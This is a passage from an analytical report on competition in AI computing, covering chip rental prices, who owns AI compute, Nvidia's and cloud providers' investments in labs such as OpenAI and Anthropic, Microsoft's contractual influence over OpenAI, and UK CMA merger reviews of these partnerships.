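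Even all of these together would show only what the favoured labs pay. Identifying a subsidy also requires knowing what Google, Amazon or Microsoft charges a similar lab in which it owns no shares. If that lab pays $100 million for a pod and Anthropic pays $90 million, Anthropic gets a 10% subsidy on its computing. If both pay $90 million, the discount is for buying in bulk.

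## Do other labs get less computing power or pay more for it?

In 2023 a large cloud provider admitted internally that it could not serve "a growing number of startups who need bursts of GPU capacity". These startups wanted to train or adapt models but couldn't commit to long contracts. Another internal document contains the complaint, mentioned earlier, about a few heavily discounted customers hoarding scarce chips. FTC staff published both passages in January 2025. They give no date for the second, but the files they received ran only to September 2024.

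So smaller developers went without chips in those years, and they probably still have more trouble getting large numbers of the newest ones than labs backed by big tech companies do. But there is no public evidence that cloud providers or Nvidia held chips back to protect labs they partly own.

### What the internal documents show

Neither document mentions a wish to hurt a partner's rivals. The first gives an ordinary commercial reason: the startups could not sign long deals. The second treats hoarding as a problem, which would be odd if it were a deliberate policy. The second document also doesn't identify the large customers or indicate whether the provider owned shares in any of them.

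Other evidence in the study does link the shortage to the partnerships. FTC staff saw signs that the partner labs' own needs had at times left providers with little computing power for other developers. At least one company in the study believed that only a few developers could surpass the best models of the day, and that partnering with a cloud provider was an important way to get enough computing power to stay ahead. A partnership could therefore disadvantage other labs even if nobody intended it to.

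AI chips seem to have been especially hard to rent in late 2023. Developers reported waiting several months to get them from the major clouds, and one told reporters that getting access was "literally not possible" without an existing contract or payment in advance. The providers were short of chips too. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and Amazon said in October that nearly every company had less than it needed. FTC staff did not know whether the provider that could not serve startups in 2023 was able to serve them by the time they wrote.

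### Rental prices in late 2026

Small customers can now rent older chips from many sellers. In mid-October 2026, Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual deals with specialist AI clouds, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price across 36 listings from 34 providers was $3.53. Actual deals were about 22% cheaper, perhaps because customers bargain or sign longer contracts, or because the two samples cover different sellers.

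At $2.74 an hour, an H100 costs about $24,000 a year. A startup with $100 million to spend could rent roughly 4,200 of them for a year, which is plenty to adapt an existing model but far too few to compete at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025. Renting that many would cost about $14.8 billion a year, and an order of that size would probably push the price up.

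Newer chips cost much more. In late November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour and its B300 at $10.85. These are implied prices rather than an index of deals, so they are not directly comparable with the $2.74. The H100's price also rose that week. A four-year-old chip would normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so a sustained rise would suggest that buyers were taking whatever chips they could get, but a single week is too short to show that.

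An hourly price also doesn't show how long the contract lasts. Suppose a startup needs 1,000 H100s for two weeks. At $2.74 an hour each, it would pay about $920,000. If the provider insists on a one-year contract at the same hourly price, the startup would owe $24 million, 26 times as much, though it could offset some of that if it can sublet the machines. If the provider also wants the money in advance, the startup has to raise it before it has anything to sell. A large lab that keeps its machines busy all year doesn't pay for idle time.

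The provider in this example offers everyone the same terms, and it may prefer long contracts as many landlords do. But a lab with a rich backer can accept those terms, while a startup often cannot. A backer's money can therefore get a lab better access even when the provider doesn't favour that lab.

### Who owns the machines

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owns the most, with about a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that around three-quarters of Google's total comes from its own chips, whereas the other four rely mainly on Nvidia.

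Everyone else's share fell from 37% to 29%, but their capacity could still have grown. If the world's total quadrupled over the period, for example, their capacity would have roughly tripled.

The owners don't use all these chips themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company that rents them out, so most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use are counted under their suppliers. The large owners also use chips to train their own models and to choose which adverts and posts people see. Epoch AI doesn't know which of these uses takes the most chips.

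Epoch AI has separately estimated how much computing power five leading developers use. It converts every chip into the number of H100s that could do the same amount of simple arithmetic.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Where the machines come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company |
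| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

All five have either a large backer or a very rich owner. That could be because nobody else can get computing power on this scale, as critics argue, or because nobody else can afford it. The estimates leave out smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere, so they can't show whether a lab that could pay has had trouble finding a seller.

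These figures are also nearly a year old. The OECD suggests that competition authorities in fast-moving markets like this one look at companies' shares of forward orders instead of last year's sales. If the five largest owners have already ordered 85% of next year's chips, for instance, a lab starting next year will find the market tighter than a 71% share implies.

For Chinese labs, the main obstacle is political. US export controls limit which chips they can buy, and would do so even if Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had never invested in an AI lab. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

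### What is left after the largest labs have bought

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, but the amount of new computing power sold worldwide grows only about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows what would happen if the top labs bought 20% of new capacity in the first year and their purchases kept growing at OpenAI's rate. Total new capacity in the first year is set at 100.

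| | New capacity worldwide | Bought by the top labs | Left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Year 2 | 250 | 80 | 170 |
| Year 3 | 625 | 320 | 305 |
| Year 4 | 1,563 | 1,280 | 283 |

For the first three years, buyers other than the top labs get more machines every year, even though their share is falling. In the fourth year they get fewer. This happens because the top labs pay for more machines, not because any seller refuses other buyers. If suppliers provide part of that money, their funding helps cause the decline.

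The top labs could not continue at this rate for long, because by the fifth year they would need more than the world's entire new supply of computing power. Epoch AI says they may take a much larger share of the world's total within a few years. If they do, their growth will depend more on how fast the industry can produce chips.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028. According to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, Patel expects the two labs to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. He also expects new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, which would make the older stock matter much less. But half of the new capacity would not give the two labs a majority of the total unless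 they already had more than half of the old capacity, so their share of new machines would have to keep rising for the forecast to come true.

### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in nine months of 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*). Its investments include OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the specialist AI cloud CoreWeave, all of which use its chips.

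If the companies had spent every dollar of that money on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia would have got back an average of $19.4 billion a quarter. That is 18% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter to 25 October 2026. The real proportion is probably lower, because the companies also pay for salaries and buildings, and because buying shares from an existing shareholder gives the company no new money. But a company with Nvidia as a shareholder may be able to borrow more and spend the loan on chips too.

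Nvidia also guarantees some of its partners' obligations. These guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion, and up to $105 billion of that relates to building data centres for OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The guarantees take effect gradually as builders complete the projects, and Nvidia had not yet paid anything under them. Even so, they may already be making OpenAI's data centres cheaper to finance. A lab without such a guarantor would have to pay more or wait longer for the same building.

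*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives a much larger figure, $540 billion. It covers Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers as well as its customers, so it does not measure support for AI labs. Commitments to suppliers can still affect competition, because reserving scarce memory and factory time years ahead may leave less for rival chip makers.

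Shishene Jing, who worked on the FTC study and owns Nvidia shares, argues that Nvidia has a conflict of interest. When chips are scarce, it could supply the companies it has invested in first, or charge the others more. Jing accepts that there is no public evidence that it has done this, but thinks Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it.

That last step assumes that favouritism would be profitable. Nvidia owns about 4% of OpenAI, so under the earlier foreclosure calculation it would gain only 0.6 cents through that stake for each dollar of chips it withheld from a rival lab. It could easily lose more than that if the rival switched to Google's chips for good.

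Nvidia has a reason to help smaller customers. Its four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue in recent years, according to Epoch AI, and several of the largest buyers, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips. Nvidia would be in a weaker position if it could sell only to those companies, so it benefits when specialist clouds and new labs grow. For the same reason, it has a motive to favour customers that buy only from Nvidia, which could hurt a lab that also wants to use Google's chips.

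Nvidia would hardly need to require the companies it invests in to buy its chips, because most companies building an AI data centre would probably choose them anyway. But its investments can determine who gets scarce chips even if it treats every order alike. Suppose two labs each want $5 billion of chips, each has $3 billion, and Nvidia sells to whoever pays first. If Nvidia invests $2 billion in one of them, that lab gets all the chips it wants and the other gets at most 60% of what it wants.

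### Alternatives to the largest suppliers

Specialist clouds give small labs an alternative to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but they also sell to large companies. Microsoft rents machines from some of them and rents those machines out to its own customers. Meta and OpenAI both use CoreWeave, a specialist cloud. A cloud with a multi-year contract from a customer that large may have few machines left for a startup. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave, which matters to labs that hope to avoid Nvidia's influence.

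More companies plan to rent out computing power. *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Meta was planning to do so and that SoftBank would start an AI cloud business in 2027. Hof expects Meta to rent out its machines only until its own models are good enough to need them, so a startup that rents from Meta could lose its supplier just as Meta's models improve. SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, so it has the same mixed motives as the existing backers.

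Google's and Amazon's chips also reduce labs' dependence on Nvidia. Broadcom doubled the computing power of the Google chips it shipped in a single quarter of 2026. But Nvidia's CUDA software works only with Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's equivalent works only with Amazon's, so a lab that switches has to rewrite the parts of its software that control the chips directly. Changing cloud providers can also be slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and was apparently still moving 17 months later.

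Switching is harder for small labs because the engineering work costs about the same however many chips they use. If the work costs $20 million, it adds 0.2% to a $10 billion computing bill but 20% to a $100 million one. The threat of losing customers to Google's chips therefore limits Nvidia's prices more for large labs than for small ones.

### SpaceX rents machines to a competitor

In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, a direct competitor. SpaceX now owns Elon Musk's AI lab and its Grok models, and has bought Cursor, a rival to Anthropic's coding tool. Jing values the deal at $45 billion. Anthropic's October prospectus gave a maximum of $120.5 billion, which may include capacity Anthropic added later or has not yet committed to use.

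This deal is good evidence that a company will sometimes sell computing power to a rival, even when it owns a competing model outright. SpaceX had expanded its data centres very quickly and then decided to rent some of them out. Its spare capacity gave it good reason to sell, as the foreclosure argument would predict. The deal is weaker evidence of how a provider with full data centres would behave.

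Jing worries that SpaceX will learn about Anthropic's training schedules and research priorities, and that it could pressure Anthropic by raising prices or providing worse service. She also suggests that SpaceX might instead compete less hard because it profits from Anthropic's success. Up to $120.5 billion of rent is a strong reason to keep Anthropic in business, so weaker competition seems the more likely danger for now. The first danger would become more serious if Grok caught up and SpaceX wanted its machines back.

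SpaceX also rents computing power to Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, and Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 despite its backers. A general shortage explains both cases better than favouritism does. If backers could always give their own labs priority, Anthropic should have been among the last to run short, although its sales had grown so fast that even a very generous backer might not have kept up.

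None of this proves that small labs get fair treatment. SpaceX may go to great trouble for a customer that could spend $120.5 billion but make no special effort for one that wants $10 million of computing power for a month.

### How to tell a shortage from favouritism

Public data cannot settle the question, because cloud providers do not publish their waiting lists or what each customer pays. The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues dates and describes thousands of investments and supply deals, so it could help researchers find companies worth comparing, except where the deals are private.

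The orders being compared should differ only in who places them. Suppose a cloud provider receives three orders on the same day, from a lab it partly owns, a rival lab and a bank. Each order is for 10,000 of the same chips for three years, with the same advance payment. The waiting times below are invented.

| Partly owned lab | Rival lab | Bank | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | General shortage |
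| 2 months | 7 months | 7 months | The provider favours its own lab |
| 5 months | 8 months | 5 months | The provider holds back the rival |

The rival waits longer than the partly owned lab in both the second and third rows, so only the bank's waiting time shows whether the provider is helping the partly owned lab or obstructing the rival. The same test works for prices.

To test this, an investigator would need each order's size, chip type, contract length, price and advance payment, along with the date the provider received it, the promised delivery date and the actual delivery date. Records of refused orders matter just as much, because sales figures leave out startups that inquired but never bought.

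Investigators could also compare how a supplier treats a lab before and after investing in it. Amazon became a shareholder in OpenAI in 2026. Suppose OpenAI's waiting time at Amazon then fell from eight months to three, while the wait for similar customers fell from eight months to six. An easing shortage would explain two months of OpenAI's improvement. The other three might be due to the investment, or to the wider partnership the companies announced at the same time, since a supplier has good reason to prioritize any customer that promises to spend more. The test would be cleaner if a backer bought or sold a large stake without changing its supply contract.

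## Do the funders control the labs they pay for?

Public evidence does not show that Amazon, Google or Microsoft controls OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft came closest, because it was OpenAI's only supplier of computing power for more than five years and used that position to bring the lab's plans closer to its own. OpenAI has since negotiated an end to most of Microsoft's restrictions, but made large concessions in return. Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google early on, so neither has had the same leverage over it.

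### Microsoft's hold over OpenAI, 2019 to 2024

*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, gives the most detailed public history of the partnership. It began in July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. At first Microsoft alone was responsible for turning the partners' new technology into products. It could also appoint a director to the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, but never did. Microsoft invested again in March 2021, when OpenAI gained some freedom to sell the technology itself. In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion, under a contract that was due to run for about eight years and gave it no right to appoint a director.

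By then Microsoft's influence came mainly from its contracts. OpenAI had to run all its models and services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and had to buy the supercomputers that Microsoft built for it. Microsoft had designed the first, from 2020, specifically for OpenAI's models. FTC staff thought other developers might struggle to adapt their models to it, even if Microsoft later rented it to them.

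Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. The licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined future system about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Each company paid the other a share of the revenue it earned from OpenAI's technology.

These terms made it much easier for Microsoft to leave the partnership than for OpenAI, which would have had no machines to run its models on. In November 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft also had the people, the computing power and the data.

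Nadella was speaking during a crisis at OpenAI. On 17 November its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice. Two days later Microsoft hired Altman, then offered a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted one. Most of the staff threatened to accept unless the board brought Altman back, which it agreed to do on 21 November.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's own staff and executives also put heavy pressure on the board. Microsoft's views on who should join the new board were not decisive. Still, Microsoft had helped to reverse the board's decision to fire its chief executive without holding a board seat. It gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings that December and gave it up in July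 2024.

Computing power gave Microsoft a more regular source of influence. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's supply to put "significant pressure" on the lab. An action by Microsoft, omitted from the public version of the decision, affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a firm whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, but it is unclear from the published text whether Microsoft stopped it.

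OpenAI sometimes acted against Microsoft's interests. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, aimed at Microsoft's own business customers. It later agreed to put ChatGPT features into Apple's devices, although Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal.

### How OpenAI loosened the contract

OpenAI's need for computing power grew quickly, and in January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply new capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go to another supplier only for capacity that Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion. In return, OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.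 Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software.

In October 2025, OpenAI became a for-profit public benefit corporation. Microsoft was left with about 27% of the company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, down from 32.5% before OpenAI's latest funding rounds, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework*. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

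Microsoft also extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, according to Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft Locks In OpenAI Partnership Through 2032*. Those rights, and Azure's rights to the API, would stay exclusive until OpenAI reached AGI. An independent panel would review any claim to have reached AGI, so OpenAI could not end the exclusivity just by announcing it. OpenAI could now run its non-API products on any cloud, according to TelecomTalk. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which suggests that the earlier contract had restricted Microsoft too.

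The two companies revised the contract again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) sets out the new terms:

- **Cloud:** Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and OpenAI's products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support what they need. OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud.
- **IP:** Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license them to others.
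- **Revenue share:** OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.
- **AGI:** OpenAI owes these payments whatever progress its technology makes. Directions on Microsoft (2026) points out that the old AGI condition has therefore gone.

Each revision gave both companies something.

| Revision | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained |
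|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft did not supply it | A large new Azure commitment |
| October 2025 | A for-profit structure and a free choice of computing suppliers | $250bn of further Azure sales, IP rights through 2032 and freedom to pursue AGI |
| April 2026 | Could sell every product through any cloud | An end to its own revenue-share payments, and income through 2030 even if OpenAI reaches AGI |

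Over these revisions Microsoft gave up its say over where OpenAI bought computing power and sold its models, but kept a large claim on the lab's money. Investors seem to have thought Microsoft came out slightly behind in April. Its shares fell by about 3%, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose a little, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*. One day's share prices are a rough guide, but exclusivity had helped Microsoft's cloud sales in the early years of the AI boom, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

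OpenAI wanted customers who already used other clouds. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited its reach among businesses, according to index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. OpenAI had already expanded a $38 billion cloud deal with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years, and had made Amazon the only outside cloud allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's new platform for businesses. OpenAI therefore accepted a narrower exclusive arrangement with Amazon, another of its backers, while it was getting out of the one with Microsoft.

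### Money without control

Microsoft gets about a fifth of OpenAI's revenue, according to market watchers cited in *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question* (Mawson, 2026). A claim on revenue gives Microsoft no say in OpenAI's decisions, but it can weaken competition between the two companies more than a shareholding does.

Suppose a business will buy from either OpenAI or Microsoft for $100, and serving it costs either company $50. If Microsoft wins the customer with its own model, it earns $50. If OpenAI wins, Microsoft receives a $20 revenue share. OpenAI keeps a $30 profit, and Microsoft's estimated 23% stake gives it a claim on $6.90 of that. Losing the customer to OpenAI costs Microsoft about $23, compared with $38.50 if it had the stake but no revenue share.

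The cap limits this effect. If OpenAI is certain to reach the cap before 2030, an extra sale only means Microsoft is paid sooner. Microsoft's announcement does not give the size of the cap.

Microsoft also depends on OpenAI as a customer. It recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its deals with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that period (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). Revenue from OpenAI then rose to $10 billion in a single quarter, nearly 11% of Microsoft's total (24matins, 2026, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*). Microsoft would therefore hurt itself badly by cutting OpenAI off.

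Microsoft is also reducing its dependence on OpenAI's models. By June 2026 it had frontier models of its own (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). Its ties to OpenAI may therefore become less important to its products even as its income from OpenAI grows. Microsoft would then again have the motive discussed earlier, that of a cloud provider to favour its own model over a lab's.

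### Other ways a backer can influence a lab

FTC staff described several less visible ways that funders could influence labs in the three partnerships they studied. They redacted most of the names, so readers can rarely tell whether a feature existed in only one partnership. The last column combines their findings with the CMA's.

| Channel | What it allows | Where investigators found it |
|---|---|---|
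| Exclusive cloud supply | The backer decides how much computing power the lab gets | Microsoft–OpenAI only |
| Reserved supercomputer | The lab gets machines built for its models | Microsoft–OpenAI, the only example FTC staff named |
| Consultation rights | The backer can advise managers on major business issues | Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic; Microsoft and OpenAI's leaders also met regularly |
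| Advance notice of important decisions | The backer can object or prepare a response | At least one, not named |
| Equal treatment of the backer's cloud | The lab cannot keep its newest models for its own service | At least one, not named |
| Financial and customer data | The backer can see which products sell | At least one, not named |
| Embedded engineers | Staff carry technical knowledge between the companies | At least one, not named |
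| Joint chip design | The lab shapes the backer's future chips | Amazon–Anthropic and Microsoft–OpenAI |

Equal-treatment rules can affect how a lab sells its models. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own service before the backer's cloud had it, or offer direct customers a substantially better version. One provider wanted equal prices, features, marketing and even commission for the lab's salespeople. Such rules give customers less reason to leave the cloud marketplace and buy directly from the lab. But the lab also reaches customers that already use the cloud, and the rules do not stop it from treating other clouds equally well.

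A lab's financial data helps a backer that sells its own models. One provider could see its partner's weekly revenue trends and how many customers used the partner's direct service. If it saw demand for a coding product growing quickly, it could move its own engineers to coding before outsiders noticed. More worrying for a lab, at least one provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. That could let it reproduce some of those models' abilities without doing all of the original research.

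Embedded engineers can pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. Some employees spent most of their time with the partner company, and one company called them "the primary vehicle" for transferring IP and technology. Labs benefit too, because a cloud provider's engineers help them deal with failures and slow software.

In joint chip design, the lab tests the backer's chips and describes what its future models will need. Anthropic has worked with Amazon on its Trainium chips, and OpenAI with Microsoft on its Maia chips. One company estimated that the work gave the backer more computing for its money. The lab can benefit too, but it takes on the lock-in described earlier. One provider also saw its partnership as a way to keep a major lab from training only on a competitor's chips.

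These rights give a backer information and a chance to argue its case, but none of them lets it decide what a lab does. Both give the backer more influence when the lab has nowhere else to buy computing power.

### What the UK authority decided

The CMA can review a completed deal as a merger, and refer it for an in-depth investigation of the harm to competition, only if three conditions are met. First, one company must have gained enough control over the other. Second, the business must be large enough in the UK, measured by its turnover or by the companies' combined share of supply. Third, the CMA must act within four months of the deal, or of learning the material facts about it.

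British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's strategy and its behaviour in the market. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that strategy without a legal majority. The highest is a controlling interest. A supplier can have material influence without owning any shares if the customer depends on it heavily enough. Moving up from one level to the next can count as a new merger.

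None of the three partnerships reached a full review of its effect on competition.

| Partnership | Decision | Deciding question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Was the deal large enough in the UK? | No |
| Google–Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Did Google have material influence? | No |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Had Microsoft moved from material influence to de facto control? | No |

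The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) covers Amazon's first $4 billion of investment. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the CMA could not find a product or service for which the two companies together supplied 25%, so it did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Amazon said it did not, but it had the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA thought such rights could contribute to material influence in some cases.

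The result is weak evidence about Amazon's influence today. If just 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from the UK, that would be about £260 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in 2024.

**Google and Anthropic.** This was the only one of the three cases in which the CMA decided that a backer lacked material influence. According to its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google had no votes or board seat, and Anthropic did not need its consent for any course of action. Google had consultation rights, but so did other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's. Internal documents showed frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, and no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in setting its strategy.

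Anthropic also seemed to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on one company. In 2023 Amazon was its main cloud provider, and Google supplied some of the rest. Anthropic sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from a range of investors.

Google's consultation rights were in a side letter that the two companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only about 18 months later, in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon's deal.

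Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI since 2019. The CMA was too late to review that change, so it examined whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control. It found "a high level of material influence" but not the power to determine OpenAI's strategy. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, found other suppliers of computing power and made deals with other companies, sometimes against Microsoft's interests.

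OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control over it. But in September 2024 it described levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs, though the public text does not name them. The companies were renegotiating their computing deal around that time, so OpenAI had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power. But the CMA found support for some of OpenAI's account in internal documents.

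The investigation began in December 2023, and the decision relied particularly on the contract's looser computing terms of January 2025, so the outcome might have been different a year earlier. The CMA opened its formal merger inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). The authority had already been collecting evidence for 15 months. Critics suggested that government pressure on regulators to promote growth may have affected the decision, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The published reasons are consistent with the facts they describe, but they neither prove nor rule out political pressure.

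The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. It had worried that Microsoft might restrict rival cloud providers' and software companies' access to OpenAI's models, but it never reached a conclusion on this, even though it had found that Microsoft had a high level of influence over OpenAI. The 2019 investment had not seemed important enough to investigate at the time, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI had no products on sale in the UK. The deadline for investigating it had passed by the time the partnership became important.

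### Several backers: more bargaining power or a shared interest?

Anthropic now buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and OpenAI buys it from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and others. On one reading, this protects the labs, because a lab with several suppliers can reject unwelcome advice from one and place its next order with another.

Anthropic has made this easier with software that decides which supplier's chips should handle each task. The software works with chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and took years of investment to build, according to Forlini. However, a lab can only bargain with money it has not already promised. If it needs $40 billion of computing next year and has committed to $34 billion, it can move $6 billion between suppliers. If its needs double to $80 billion, it can move $46 billion. If demand slumped, it would lose most of this bargaining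 power.

The backers can also be seen as rivals that now share an interest in the same lab. The CMA gave less weight to Google's consultation rights partly because other investors might want different things. Amazon and Google do disagree about whose chips Anthropic should use, but both would like it to keep renting computing power from cloud companies, and both profit when it beats a lab in which they own no shares.

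Anthropic's backers can all own shares in it and still compete just as hard for its orders. Suppose two cloud companies each own 14% of a lab, and filling its order would cost either of them $6 billion. If one offers to fill it for $8 billion, the other can win the order by offering slightly less, and make almost $2 billion in profit. Its shares in the lab are worth about the same whichever company fills the order at that price, so they give it no reason to stop bidding.

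The danger is greater for a new lab that wants to compete with the lab they partly own. Suppose a newcomer's order would earn a cloud provider $100 million, but the newcomer would eventually take $1 billion of profit from Anthropic. Amazon would lose $146 million through its 14.6% stake in Anthropic. If only Amazon and Google have suitable machines, and the newcomer would choose Amazon if both were willing to sell, Amazon's results are as follows:

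| | Google would refuse the newcomer | Google would supply the newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon supplies it | Loses $46m | Loses $46m |
| Amazon refuses | No change | Loses $146m |

Amazon does best by doing whatever it expects Google to do, whether that is refusing the newcomer or selling to it. Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic puts it in much the same position. If Google had no such stake and no model of its own, it would take the $100 million, and Amazon would gain nothing by refusing. Shared ownership therefore makes it possible, but not certain, that both will turn the newcomer away.

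Backers would lose their reason to refuse a newcomer if even one outside supplier had enough machines. That supplier might be Oracle or a specialist cloud that Nvidia does not partly own. No public evidence shows that backers have refused a newcomer in this way, and the example assumes that they know how much business the newcomer would take from Anthropic.

Both readings can be right. Having several backers makes Anthropic less dependent on any one of them, but it also leaves a new lab with fewer large compute suppliers that have no stake in Anthropic's success.

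### Anthropic's plan to lease its own data centres

Anthropic warns investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft is "multifaceted and complex", according to Forlini. The three suppliers also compete with Anthropic, own shares in it and use its models. They could put their own need for computing power first, and they may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business and computing needs, which "could inform their competitive strategies".

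Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against investor lawsuits, so the warning does not show that a supplier has misused what it learned. But Anthropic thought the risk serious enough to mention despite its commercial interest in staying on good terms with these suppliers.

Anthropic's response is a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners find the land, electricity and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing power from them. It began signing these contracts around the end of September 2026 and expects them to make up "a growing share" of its investment in computing.

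When Anthropic leases machines elsewhere, a cloud company cannot divert them to its own products and sees less of how Anthropic uses them. The plan also gives Anthropic leverage in negotiations with the clouds, because it can threaten to expand its own sites instead. The benefit will come slowly, since Anthropic has already committed to paying the three clouds large sums well into the 2030s.

Leasing also creates new dependence. Broadcom takes over some of the cloud providers' role by letting Anthropic pay rent with notes. Google designed some of the chips that Anthropic leases outside the clouds, and it can still estimate how fast its competitor plans to grow from the size and timing of the orders.

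## Can a company without a large backer still enter?

New AI labs still appear, but nearly all the prominent ones founded since 2023 have taken money from Nvidia, a cloud provider or both. Mistral, a French developer, is the closest to an exception. Startups that build products on other companies' models can enter more easily, and some of them now get the models free for their first months.

### Four early labs

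Stability AI became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a free image generator. It raised $101 million from investment funds that autumn and trained its models on machines rented from Amazon. By early 2024 it reportedly owed close to $100 million, much of it to cloud providers, and had quarterly revenue of less than $5 million. Its chief executive left in March. New investors rescued the company that summer, and it survives as a smaller maker of image and audio tools.

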